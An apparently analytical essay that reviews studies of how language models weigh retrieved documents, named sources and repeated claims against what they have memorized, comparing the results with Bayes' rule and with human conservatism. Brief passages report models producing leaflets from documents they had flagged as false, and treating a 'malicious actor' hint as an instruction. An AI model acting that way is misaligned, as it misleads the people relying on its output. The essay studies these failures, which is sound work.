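GPT-4o and Claude Opus both accepted correct documents about 90 percent of the time, but GPT-4o accepted false ones almost twice as often as Opus did. Opus was therefore better at telling correct documents from false ones. If it had only been more likely to keep its own answers, it would have rejected more of the correct documents too.

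The same paper's appendix lists much lower figures for "context bias", 30.4 percent for GPT-4o and 15.7 percent for Claude Opus, which are half of 60.8 and 31.3. Wu and colleagues apparently divided the same errors by a total that also includes the questions on which only the document was right, weighting the two groups equally. Their accuracy figures fit this reading, since each is the average of a model's success rates in the two groups. A program that always copied the document would have an accuracy of 50 percent. Llama-3 scored 50.0, GPT-4o 61.5 and Claude Opus 74.3.

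How much GPT-4o ought to trust a document depends on how often documents are right, so this evidence alone doesn't show that it is gullible. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) expresses this in terms of odds. When context and memory disagree, the odds that the context is correct are the odds for such disagreements in general, multiplied by a likelihood ratio for whatever distinguishes this one. In the version of ClashEval that Pham Van and Tran ran, 89 percent of the records had an altered document. Nobody told the models in the original study to expect errors at anything like that rate, and few people would use a search system that was wrong so often.

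If the rates in the table held elsewhere, Claude Opus would do better than a program that copied every document only where documents were right in fewer than about 86 percent of these conflicts. For GPT-4o, the threshold is about 77 percent. In Pham Van and Tran's tests on ClashEval with a small Llama model, GenRead, which ignores the document and answers from memory, beat their system. But GenRead declined to answer 62 percent of the questions, and on the unaltered documents it scored 53.9 points lower than their system. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

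Wu and colleagues also tried adding four related documents to the original one. This reduced how often GPT-4o took the false answer from 58.2 to 38.3 percent (the single-document figure differs slightly from the one in the table), while its acceptance of correct documents fell only from 90.3 to 86.8 percent. Claude Opus took false answers only slightly less often, down from 28.7 to 23.7 percent, and its acceptance of correct documents fell further, from 90.1 to 77.8 percent. If the extra documents had nothing to do with the answer, they should not have changed these rates. They might have helped GPT-4o by supplying related facts that counted against the false answer, or they might only have distracted it from the altered passage.

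### The two gradients

Across the questions, the models followed the document less often as its error grew. Wu and colleagues fitted straight lines to these rates, and the lines for better-performing models started lower and fell faster. For errors of the same size, Claude Opus followed false documents 30 percent less often than GPT-4o.

Larger errors are usually less plausible, so the direction is right. But the benchmark measures error as distance from its reference answer, which can be a poor guide to plausibility. One of its examples gives the men's Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating as 49.45 seconds, a pace of more than 700 kilometres an hour. GPT-4o accepted a document that gave about ten times that, 8 minutes 10 seconds. The benchmark treats this as the most extreme kind of error, although it is the least implausible time in the set.

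The comical changes have a different problem. On a chart of context-following, good use of evidence can look the same as ignoring the document. GPT-4o's memorized answer for the birthplace of a man named Ivan Rybovalov was Kharkiv. After reading that he was born in Simpsonsopolis, it answered Simferopol, which was correct. It had recovered the right city from the garbled name, or perhaps from some other clue in the passage.

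Wu and colleagues also sorted the memorized answers into ten equal bands by token probability, as a measure of confidence. In every domain, the models followed the document less in the higher bands. The fitted lines had slopes ranging from -0.1 to -0.45. On the steepest line, the rate of following the document fell by 4.5 percentage points for each 10-point increase in the memorized answer's probability. The researchers conclude that models selectively defer to documents when they are less certain.

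That is a fair description of the averages. Whether the models respond in proportion to the evidence is harder to say, because an agent that always gives its most probable answer doesn't respond gradually on any one question. It keeps its answer until the evidence against it is strong enough, then switches completely. In the olanzapine example, with the other credences kept in proportion, the agent adopts 45 mg only when its credence in 20 mg is below about 0.90. The threshold is about 0.99 for 30 mg, about 0.32 for 12 mg, and almost zero for 300 mg.

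An agent that gives 20 mg a credence of 0.20 adopts three of the four documents' doses. At 0.60 it adopts two, at 0.95 one, and just above 0.99 none. Averaged over the four documents, its adoption rate appears to decline smoothly from 75 percent to zero, although it either adopts or rejects each dose outright. A program with no degrees of belief, only a separate cut-off for each question, could produce the same decline. The slopes in ClashEval may therefore come from differences between questions.

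A flat line wouldn't rule out graded belief either. The 30 mg document raises the agent's credence in that dose to 0.97 if it starts out 60 percent sure of 20 mg, and to 0.78 if it starts out 95 percent sure. The agent answers 30 mg both times, so counting answers doesn't reveal the difference. Bayes' rule doesn't predict a straight line, either. Most of the resistance should appear among the most confident answers, because raising credence from 0.90 to 0.99 multiplies the odds by 11, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.60 multiplies them by 1.5.

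To look for graded belief, researchers have to measure how far a model's probabilities move on the same question. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gives models up to 16 pieces of evidence about a hypothesis and adds up the change in log-odds from each model's own starting point. It measures the change in decibans, where ten decibans multiply the odds by ten. (The database's ratio of 190 would be about 23 decibans.) Every model gave the true outcome more probability after 16 pieces than after none. But a large response to evidence can still be the wrong size. Qwen3 with its reasoning turned off moved most and also had the worst Brier score, a measure of how far probabilities are from what turned out to be true.

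Another way around the threshold is to ask for an answer that can move by degrees. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) works out what a Bayesian observer should predict when a source states how likely a coin is to land heads. If the source states a chance of s, and is right with probability r and otherwise uninformative, the observer should predict rs + (1 - r)/2. A source that is right 80 percent of the time and states 0.90 should produce a prediction of 0.82. A model that repeats 0.90 is treating the source as infallible. A dose from a drug reference doesn't allow such a compromise, because averaging 20 and 45 would give a number that neither source supports.

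### Whether token probability measures confidence

The confidence gradient is only as reliable as the measure of confidence. Wu and colleagues averaged the log probabilities of the tokens in each memorized answer. Converted back to a probability, this average can be much higher than the probability of the whole answer. Suppose a name takes four tokens, the first with a probability of 0.30 and the other three with 0.98 each, because the rest of the name is obvious once it has begun. The whole name has a probability of about 0.28, but the converted average is 0.73.

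Their own appendix shows how poorly these averages matched accuracy:

| Model and domain | Average probability of the memorized answer (percent) | Memorized answers that were correct (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all domains | 67.5 | 46.7 |
| GPT-4o, drug doses | 81.8 | 57.8 |
| GPT-4o, news | 46.9 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4o, Olympic records | 49.8 | 62.8 |
| GPT-3.5, all domains | 57.3 | 34.4 |
| Llama-3, all domains | 73.2 | 22.8 |

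Llama-3 was the least accurate of the three models but had the highest average token probability. Within a model, token probability still separates more certain answers from less certain ones, which is enough to measure a gradient. But a token probability of 0.73 should not be used in Bayes' rule as a credence of 0.73.

Different measures of confidence can also give different results about whether evidence has had an effect. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) compares the confidence a model states in words with token probability and with how often the model repeats an answer when sampled several times. Irrelevant evidence significantly changed token probability (p = 0.012), but not stated confidence (p = 0.059) or repeated sampling (p = 0.366). Relevant evidence significantly changed only stated confidence. A researcher could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model by choosing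 a different measure. However, several of these results are close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, so they don't prove that the measures track different things.

*Oops, Wait* (2026), which studies models that reason in writing before they answer, reports more encouraging results. For one model, R1-32B, the gap in token probability between correct and incorrect reasoning correlated at 0.99 with the confidence the model reported. The rank correlation was 1.00, which suggests that the comparison rests on a small number of grouped points. These correlations show that the model's probabilities and reported confidence are consistent with each other, but both could be too high.

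Even a well-calibrated probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In the coin example from *Same Answer, Different Future*, an observer who starts with no idea of the coin's bias and sees k heads in n tosses should predict heads with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). Two heads in two tosses give 0.75, and so do 74 heads in 98 tosses. If ten tails follow, the first prediction drops to 0.21 and the second only to 0.68. Credence is enough to apply Bayes' rule when a question has a fixed answer and the source's reliability is known, but when the task is to estimate a rate or a tendency, two equally confident models can be right to update by very different amounts on the same evidence.

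### Using the probabilities to correct the answer

Wu and colleagues' simplest correction has the model answer once without the document and once with it, then keeps the answer with the higher average token probability. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5 to 69.3 percent.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the probabilities of memorized answers were spread almost evenly, while those of answers given with a document were heavily skewed. The researchers therefore compared percentiles, which rank each answer's probability among answers of its own kind. This brought GPT-4o's accuracy to 75.4 percent. Errors from following a false document fell from 30.4 to 10.7 percent, and errors from keeping a false memorized answer rose from 2.1 to 8.5 percent. (These figures are again halved. Within each group of questions, the first error rate fell from 60.8 to about 21 percent, and the second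 rose from about 4 to 17 percent.) GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 improved by about as much.

When answers were replaced at random with memorized ones until the stubborn errors also reached 8.5 percent, accuracy was only 57.5 percent. So the probabilities contained information about which answer to trust that GPT-4o didn't fully use in its ordinary answers. In the terms Fischer and Ravizza use for action, this looks more like a weakness of reactivity than of receptivity, although a probability that predicts error is much less than a recognized reason.

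The correction lowers accuracy when the document is right, but this loss is not visible in the overall score because half of that score comes from questions on which the document is wrong. By rough arithmetic from the published rates, the correction would stop helping GPT-4o if documents were right in more than about three-quarters of the conflicts. It also needs a set of earlier answers from which to compute percentiles, and those percentiles would be different if the set included fewer false documents.

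Confidence estimates can also be inaccurate on new material. Pham Van and Tran used questions about facts stored in a database to train a small program to estimate how likely each candidate answer was to be right. On ClashEval's passages, with the Llama model, its estimates averaged 49 percent for answers that were right 18 percent of the time.

They also explain why some other corrections fail. A method called AdaCAD pushes the answer further toward the document the more the document changes the model's next-token probabilities. But the size of a disagreement doesn't depend on which side is wrong. In their tests with false documents, AdaCAD's weight averaged 0.375 when the model's memorized answer was right and 0.367 when it wasn't. On questions the model could answer correctly by itself, AdaCAD answered wrongly for 70 percent of the false documents, compared with 20 percent for the unmodified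 model.

*CoCoA* (2025) adds measures of how concentrated the probabilities are with the document and without it, which can differ. At each token it blends the two sets of probabilities, using a weight from 0 (memory alone) to 1 (the document-based answer alone). This is closer to Bayes' rule because it accounts for confidence on both sides. But confidence doesn't establish reliability, since a model can be very sure what a document says without having any reason to think the document is true.

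### The gradients in newer models

Lai and Huang's *FutureBench* (2026) is the closest thing to a rerun with models from 2025. They asked each model about dated news events and gave it a fluent passage supporting a false answer, with a prompt telling it to give the answer it believed correct. They counted a question as known if the model had answered it correctly without a passage. The percentages below are for events before the models' training cutoffs, the dates when their training data end.

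| Model | Took the false answer, known questions | Took the false answer, unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 21.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1 | 76.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2 | 91.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0 | 92.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.1 | 94.0 |

All five models resisted more when they knew the answer, as the confidence gradient would predict. On questions about events after its cutoff, GPT-5.1 could answer only 4.6 percent by itself and took the false answer 92.0 percent of the time. The comparison is coarser than Wu's because it has only two levels. The unknown questions also include some that the model had declined to answer. In those cases the passage contradicted no memorized answer, so following it may have been reasonable. The table can't show that GPT-5.1 has improved on GPT-4o's 60.8 percent, because the prompts and passages were different. Jeripity Venkata's tests in 2026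 also found that GPT-5.5 and Claude resisted more on famous facts, at least under some instructions.

The plausibility gradient also appears in newer models, but it is now clearer in what they disclose than in what they do. Luo and colleagues asked five recent models to carry out tasks, such as drafting a leaflet, using documents that contradicted facts the models knew. The models also rated how plausible each document was. They pointed out a conflict almost every time for the least plausible documents, but only about 25 percent of the time for the most plausible ones. The share of tasks they carried out rose with plausibility from roughly 80 percent to nearly all, and almost all of that rise came from Claude Sonnet 5. The other four models largely did as they were asked, even when they had flagged the document as false.

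## Experiments that vary how reliable the evidence is

ClashEval varied how far a document's claim was from the truth, but did not tell the models who had written the document. Other researchers have kept the claim the same and varied the support for it. When they also state how accurate a source is, they can calculate how much a model's answer should change and compare that with how much it actually changes.

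### Sound, flawed and lucky evidence

*From Evidence to Belief*, by Kim, Kim and Thorne, covers the widest range of evidence. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on school science questions, quiz questions and arithmetic word problems, each paired with a passage supporting the right answer. One question asks which organelles animal cells use to convert food into energy, and its passage names mitochondria.

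The researchers turned these passages into five other kinds. A conflicting passage names chloroplasts instead of mitochondria. An incomplete passage lacks about half the original sentences. A contradictory passage keeps them all and adds negated versions of half of them. An irrelevant passage belongs to another question. In a coincidental passage, the right answer comes up by luck, for example because a conversation happened to make someone think of mitochondria.

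They then measured the models' average confidence by stated figures, token probability and repeated sampling. Confidence should rise with evidence for an answer, fall with evidence against it, and stay the same with irrelevant evidence. These are GPT-4o's results on the science questions, in percent:

| Passage supplied | Stated confidence | Token probability | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
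| None | 92.5 | 62.1 | 73.0 |
| Original | 98.6 | 79.9 | 91.5 |
| Incomplete | 94.8 | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Contradictory | 97.7 | 81.3 | 90.5 |
| Coincidental | 90.2 | 83.3 | 88.0 |
| Irrelevant | 86.1 | 56.5 | 70.0 |
| Conflicting | 87.5 | 65.3 | 67.5 |

As expected for supporting evidence, the original passages raised both models' average confidence on all three sets of questions and by all three measures.

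Conflicting passages significantly lowered only GPT-4o's stated confidence (p = 0.003). On the arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5's average stated confidence rose from 74 percent without a passage to 93.1 percent with a conflicting one, while its accuracy fell from 7.8 percent to 2.3 percent. Kim and colleagues conclude that models do not reliably treat conflicting passages as evidence against their answers.

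The measure doesn't quite support that conclusion, because it records confidence in whatever answer the model gives. Suppose a model is 90 percent sure of mitochondria, reads the conflicting passage, and answers chloroplasts with 80 percent confidence. Its confidence in mitochondria has fallen from 90 percent to at most 20, but the measure records a drop of only ten points. GPT-3.5's arithmetic results suggest that it followed false solutions too readily rather than ignoring them. A proper test would track the probability the model gives to the same answer before and after it reads the passage.

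The result for contradictory passages is harder to justify. A text that both asserts and denies the same thing should carry less weight than a consistent one, but GPT-3.5's stated confidence on the science questions was 94.5 percent with the contradictory passages and 94.3 percent with the originals. Adding more negated sentences, until there were as many as original sentences, made no difference. The models may have resolved the contradiction by relying on the sentences that agreed with what they had memorized, which would justify keeping the answer but hardly with the same confidence.

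Coincidental passages raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 73 to 88 percent, and its token probability rose even higher than with the original passages. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a failure to detect that the evidence is unreliable. But the guesses in the science and quiz passages were all correct, so adopting them always improved the score. Nobody tested whether the models would also adopt wrong guesses.

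In the arithmetic version, a coincidental passage contains faulty working that ends in the correct number. GPT-3.5 answered 84.3 percent of these problems correctly, close to its 95.1 percent with sound working. GPT-4o's score fell from 97.0 to 54.0 percent. GPT-4o probably detected the faulty working more often and relied less on the resulting number. If so, its lower score reflects better use of evidence.

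Irrelevant passages lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on science questions from 67 to 53 percent. The results were closer to those without a passage when the passages came from a very different field, such as an arithmetic passage paired with a science question. So the models may have mistaken passages on related topics for relevant evidence, as a person might when given a biology text with a biology question.

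For the science questions, Kim and colleagues also wrote pairs of passages that gave the same right answer with stronger or weaker support. They contrasted an authoritative source with an anonymous post, a detailed account with a vague one, recent findings with old ones, and a controlled experiment with an eyewitness. The stronger passages significantly raised stated confidence (p = 0.015) and agreement across samples (p = 0.038), but not token probability. In the runs with stated confidence, authoritative sources and detailed accounts lowered accuracy. The confidence moved in the right direction, but the experiment can't show whether it moved far enough, because the likelihood ratios of the passages are unknown.

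### Which web pages win

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, used real web pages. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages on both sides. They then showed a model one paragraph for each answer and told it to use only the information in the text. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these pairings in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supported, counting both orders of presentation and at least five opposing paragraphs. The set for Llama 2 Chat had 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs. The other models, including GPT-4 and Claude Instant, were also from 2023.

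A paragraph's readability and range of vocabulary did not correlate with winning, but its similarity to the question correlated strongly in every model except GPT-4. The researchers then had Claude Instant edit the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in an objective tone had a neutral or negative effect on win rates, compared with a control edit that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding a sentence at the top stating that the text was about the question raised win rates substantially.

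That last effect is a clear failure, since such a sentence has a likelihood ratio of 1. Favoring relevant pages is reasonable, though, because a page that barely touches on aspartame is weak evidence about it. The models' indifference to references is also less of a failure than it looks. Wan and colleagues took references and neutral tone from research on what people find credible, which is not the same as what makes a page likely to be true. Claude Instant had added the references to finished paragraphs, and the models couldn't look them up. The paragraphs also lacked web addresses and dates, which would have been better clues to reliability.

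### Named sources and repeated claims

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, restored information about the source but removed almost all other context. They gave 13 openly available models pairs of tables that differed in one detail about a fictional person, building or company, such as a date of birth. Because the subjects were fictional, no model had a memorized answer. The researchers credited each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user, and measured how much these labels changed the probability of each answer.

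The models mostly ranked the sources similarly. Overall, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, ahead of individuals and social media users, and 11 of the 13 models favored both kinds of institution over both kinds of person. All the models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. This ordering is sensible for dates of birth, but would be less so for a government's account of its own misconduct.

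Repetition overturned the models' preference for the government table. The researchers set one government table against social media tables arranged in three ways, and measured how far the models' preferences shifted from the baseline of a single table from one user.

| Tables set against the government's | Average shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 |
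| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |
| One table credited to two users | 6.2 |

A user who posts the same table twice has provided no new evidence, so the 30-point shift should have been zero. Two users who agree provide the same evidence whether their names appear above two tables or one, so the shifts of 33.9 and 6.2 points should have been equal. The models responded mostly to the repeated text, and the number of users had little effect. Instructing the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training of a small Gemma model, combined with a prompt about credibility, worked better, cutting the repetition effect from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

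The models also performed poorly when the evidence supported no answer. For two conflicting tables without sources, the clearly correct option was "Can't be answered", but only one of the 13 models gave it more than half the probability.

In both of these studies, the models' judgments about evidence did not always match how they used it. Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing single paragraphs were and found that the ratings had little correlation with win rates. Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models' answers favored the same source as their behavior did, and more strongly, but in 38 they favored the opposite source. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, a model can be receptive to a source's credibility when someone asks about it and fail to react to it when answering a question.

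### A source with a stated accuracy

When the source is a government agency or a newspaper, an experimenter can test only the direction of the model's response. Testing its size requires specifying how often the source is right. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues did this in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), using four-choice exam questions and two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B. They added a hint to each question in which a predictor with a stated accuracy named one of the four choices. They then sampled at least 200 answers, each with written reasoning, and measured how often the model picked the named choice. Using these frequencies avoids the problems of token probability.

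If the predictor is right with probability r and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong choices, it names choice X with probability r when X is right and (1 - r)/3 when X is wrong. The likelihood ratio is therefore

r / [(1 - r)/3] = 3r / (1 - r)

Take a question on which the model chooses X 40 percent of the time without a hint, and suppose the predictor names X.

| Stated accuracy | Likelihood ratio | Correct credence in X, starting from 0.40 |
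|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 1 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 57 | 0.97 |

A predictor that is right 25 percent of the time does no better than chance, so its hint should change nothing. One that is right only 5 percent of the time is good evidence against X. But both models moved toward X on average even when the stated accuracy was at or below chance. A Qwen model that shifted by the average amount would end above 0.40, when it should have dropped to 0.10.

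The stated accuracy made some difference, but far too little. Raising it from 5 to 95 percent should multiply the odds of X by about 360, but it multiplied them by only about 4.3 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. On the logarithmic scale that Guo and colleagues use, these increases are 25 and 7 percent of the correct change.

In other tests, the hint named a source but didn't state its accuracy. "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" raised the odds of X by a factor of at least 7 in both models, enough to raise a probability of 0.40 to about 0.83. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still multiplied the odds by about 1.5. When the hint said a professor thought the answer was *not* X, the odds of X fell by a factor of about 22 in Qwen and 4.5 in Gemma. The models' answers therefore depended much more on what the hint claimed than on who made the claim.

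Surprisingly, the shifts had the form that Bayes' rule predicts. Evidence with a fixed likelihood ratio should multiply the odds of the hinted answer by the same factor whatever the starting odds, and leave the relative odds of the other choices unchanged. Guo and colleagues found both patterns, at least approximately, for hints from a professor, a friend and a dog. The responses resembled Bayesian updating with a badly mistaken estimate of how reliable a dog's hints are.

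They suggest that training may be responsible. In a simulation with a much smaller model, they rewarded it equally for following an informative and an uninformative source, and it learned to follow both. This shows that such training could produce the pattern, but not that it did so in Qwen or Gemma. In some of their written reasoning, the models treated the malicious actor's suggestion as an instruction, so they may have been complying with it rather than believing it.

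Larger models may do better, and training can help. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) studies a source that contradicts the model's answer to a two-choice question and states its own reliability. The model should switch only if that reliability exceeds its initial credence in its answer. After training on preferred and rejected answers, models switched more often as the stated reliability rose, and they needed a higher figure to switch when their initial credence was higher. They gave the figure more weight than the source's prestige, and they handled reliability values that had not appeared in training.

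### A stranger's report

Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, tested larger models in a game with two urns, one containing mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model sees a chip from one urn, without knowing which, and another participant reports the color of a second chip from the same urn. The report is truthful 80 percent of the time. The prompt omits this figure, so the model has to estimate the participant's reliability before using the report.

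If the report's reliability is estimated at 0.5, the report is worthless as evidence, because a red report is then equally likely from either urn. When 70 percent of the chips in the red urn are red and 70 percent in the blue urn are blue, a red report has a likelihood ratio of 1.63 at the true reliability of 0.8, and 2.33 at full trust (a reliability of 1). The larger of two GPT-5.6 models almost always stated one of the two extremes, with 0.5 in 33 to 39 percent of sessions and full trust in 59 to 66 percent, depending on its reasoning setting. Claude Opus 5 never stated 0.5, and its averages for different participants ranged from 0.86 to 0.92.

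The chips and reports were the same for everyone, so the participant's description should have made no difference. But the smaller GPT-5.6 model, at its high reasoning setting, treated the report as worthless in 46 percent of sessions when the prompt described the participant as Black and in 9 percent when it described them as white. When the model credited the report, it trusted Black participants slightly more than white participants, 0.85 against 0.81. Arnold and colleagues attribute the difference in how often the model dismissed the report to training against the use of protected attributes, which they think leads models to discard the evidence along with the description.

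The most common written justification was that the participant had no track record, and several models inferred from this that truth and falsehood were equally likely. This inference is mistaken, because not knowing someone's record is no reason to think they report colors at random. A warning that reports "are not always accurate" is undercutting evidence, and should have lowered trust somewhat. With the warning, the smaller GPT-5.6 model at its low reasoning setting discarded reports about twice as often, in 72 percent of sessions with Black participants and 37 percent with white ones. When it still credited the report, its average trust fell only from 0.83 to 0.77.

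Evidence about the participant's record worked much better. In a version with twelve rounds, the researchers scored the model's reliability estimates and revealed after each round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the difference in trust between Black and white participants with identical records was below 0.02 in four of the five model configurations. Scoring the estimates without revealing whether the reports were true made most models discard even more reports.

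### Updates that are too small and too large

Other researchers have compared models' probabilities with the posterior, the probability that Bayes' rule gives after the evidence. Their results don't show one consistent bias. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), the correlation between actual and correct updates increased with model size, but every model updated too little. A model that always updates half as far as it should would still have a perfect correlation. In the repeated games of *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B updated by about the right amount early on and by too little later.

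*AutoDiscovery* (2025) reports the opposite error, overreacting to new evidence. A model with a strong prior in favor of a hypothesis was given new experimental results and reported a probability of 0.51, while an explicit Bayesian calculation gave 0.74. The paper attributes this to training models to follow instructions, which may teach them to rely on whatever information is in their context. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models searching for good experimental conditions also overreacted to new data. They lost most of their initial belief after the first results, but their later updates were better.

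Agreement with Bayes' rule can also mean very little if the inputs are wrong. Some researchers calculate the correct posterior from the model's own estimates of how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeats experiments first done with people. In one study, 99 percent of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios were infinite, meaning that the model assigned the evidence zero probability if the hypothesis was false. Applying Bayes' rule correctly to such estimates produces near-certainty that the evidence doesn't warrant.

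In an earlier and more optimistic paper, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson argued that suitably trained language models can hold coherent degrees of belief and revise them rationally. They trained versions of T5 from scratch on an artificial language with 200 names and two relations, which work like "comes before" and "comes after". If a comes before b and b comes before c, then a comes before c, so learning one fact about the order should change the probability of others.

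The researchers trained the models only on consistent texts, but the models' beliefs were inconsistent at first. Further training on texts the models had generated themselves made their beliefs more coherent. When the researchers introduced new evidence, this self-training also spread the evidence's effects to related beliefs, roughly in line with Bayes' rule. Without self-training, the models did not keep their beliefs coherent.

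Betz and Richardson claim only that *some* suitably trained model can be rational, so one good example is enough to support their claim. But their example is very different from a model reading a web page. Their models revised beliefs through further training, not by reading a document in the context. Their artificial language also has no way to say who made a statement or how often that source is wrong, so the models could learn what follows from a piece of evidence without ever having to decide how far to believe it.

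### How people compare

People don't follow Bayes' rule very closely either. In the standard experiment, which the urn game of Arnold and colleagues adapts, one bag contains 700 red and 300 blue poker chips and another has the proportions reversed. Someone picks a bag at random, draws twelve chips, replacing each one before drawing the next, and gets eight red and four blue. The probability that this is the mostly red bag is 0.97. Ward Edwards, in *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (1968), reported that typical answers were between 0.7 and 0.8. On the logarithmic scale, someone who answers 0.75 has made about a third of the correct change. He called this conservatism, and noted that opinions changed in an orderly way, roughly in proportion to the correct amounts, but by too little.

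Griffin and Tversky (1992), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, explained why people sometimes err in the other direction. They distinguished the strength of evidence (how extreme or striking it is) from its weight (how credible it is or how large the sample is). People pay too much attention to strength and too little to weight. Suppose a coin lands on one side 60 percent of the time, but you don't know which. Three heads in three spins and ten heads in seventeen both give a credence of 0.77 that the coin favors heads, because each has three more heads than tails. Three heads in a row looks more impressive, and people tend to be overconfident after short, lopsided sequences and underconfident after long, nearly even ones.

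The results from Guo and colleagues look like an extreme form of this error. The hint's claim is its strength and the stated accuracy is its weight, and the models responded mainly to the claim. Qwen made 25 percent of the correct change, not far below the third that Edwards's figures imply. The two figures measure different things, though, because Edwards varied the chips drawn from bags whose contents everyone knew, while Guo and colleagues varied the reliability of the source.

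If people miss the Bayesian standard badly and we still regard them as responsive to reasons, it seems unfair to require more of a model. This is a good reply to anyone who demands exact posteriors. Helton's argument supports it, since she holds that people are never rationally required to do what they can't. McHugh doesn't require exact amounts either, only that a believer's view of the reasons should vary in an understandable way as the situation varies. Edwards's subjects met that condition, because they moved toward the right bag, though too little.

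The reply doesn't apply to a model that moves toward an answer because a source with below-chance accuracy recommended it. That model is moving in the wrong direction, which conservatism can't explain. Guo and colleagues didn't test people on the same questions, so some people might make the same error, particularly if they overlooked the source's stated accuracy. But *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites research going back to 1951 in which people adjusted how much they accepted according to a source's credibility.

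Repetition is a harder case because it also sways people. Schuster and colleagues cite experiments in which a single repetition made a claim seem more accurate, sometimes even overriding the source's credibility. Being swayed by repetition is not a response to reasons, even though many people do it. But we don't conclude that people can't respond to reasons, because they do so in many other situations, and we should judge a model the same way if it does too. The revised trust in the twelve-round urn game is some evidence that a model can.

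## Capital cities: the effect of wording and irrelevant text

One of the four tests of responsiveness is whether a model's answer stays the same when features with no bearing on the truth change. To apply it, researchers keep a claim and its support fixed and change everything else. They often use a single false sentence about a capital city. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and counted how often they answered London and how often Warsaw.

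The sentence has no source or detail, so it is weak evidence against such a well-known fact. The prompt is also ambiguous, as Yu and colleagues point out, because it doesn't specify whether the model should give the real capital or treat the sentence as overwriting it. The share of London answers therefore means little by itself, and it is more useful to study what raises or lowers it.

### Famous countries and famous cities

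Yu and colleagues paired each of 248 countries with the capitals of the others to make 62,992 prompts. They tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and Pythia, in sizes up to 2.8 billion weights. Pythia's training text is public, so they could count how often each name appeared in it.

The models gave the memorized capital more often when the country was common in the training text. The test about well-supported memories requires this, since a model has usually read more statements about the capital of a common country. The models also gave the memorized capital more often when the false city was common. For example, they accepted Beijing as some other country's capital less often than they accepted Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. This is also sensible, because a reader who knows that Beijing is the capital of China has a good reason to doubt that it is also the capital of Poland, but may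 know nothing about Palikir that rules it out.

As model size increased, models relied more on memory, first for the most common countries and then for rarer ones. These results are consistent with a system that weighs the false sentence against what it has learned. They are equally consistent with a system in which repetition in training makes an association hard to displace, whether or not the repeated statements were true or independent of one another.

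### The replication

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment in September 2026 with 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. They used 47,299 prompts about capitals and smaller sets about athletes' sports, books' authors, companies' headquarters and founders, and countries' official languages.

Larger models again gave the memorized answer more often, with an overall rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of memorized answers. This is partly because small models have memorized less. GPT-2 and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights never named the right author of a book even without a false sentence, so they had no conflict to resolve. The correlation was weakest for capitals (0.48) and official languages (0.43), the two subjects that all but the smallest models had memorized well. The trend also does not hold at every step within a family.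 When the researchers compared the probabilities of the two cities, Pythia's 2.8-billion-weight model gave the false capital the higher probability 29 percent of the time, and its 12-billion-weight model did so 51 percent of the time.

The effect of a country name's frequency met the researchers' criterion in 17 of the 31 models. For the following table, they sorted countries into ten equal groups by how common their names are in general English text.

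| Model | Memorized answers, rarest countries (percent) | Memorized answers, most common countries (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5.8 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-12B | 10.9 | 74.5 |
| Ministral-3 Instruct 14B | 62.6 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3-Base-14B | 25.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.4 | 9.3 |

Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations for the flat results in the larger Qwen3 models. Qwen3 learned from 36 trillion tokens, compared with Pythia's 300 billion, so it may have stored even rare capitals firmly. Alternatively, the frequency of names in general text may be a poor guide to their frequency in Qwen3's training data, which is not public. Qwen3-14B is weak evidence either way because it almost never gave the memorized capital, which left little room for frequency to make a difference. Qwen3-Base-14B, the version without further training, is better evidence because it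 kept the memorized capital about a quarter of the time for rare and common countries alike.

If firm storage explains the flat line, the line is not a failure, because equally well-supported beliefs should be equally resistant to contradiction. But we would then expect high resistance, and in these models it was low everywhere.

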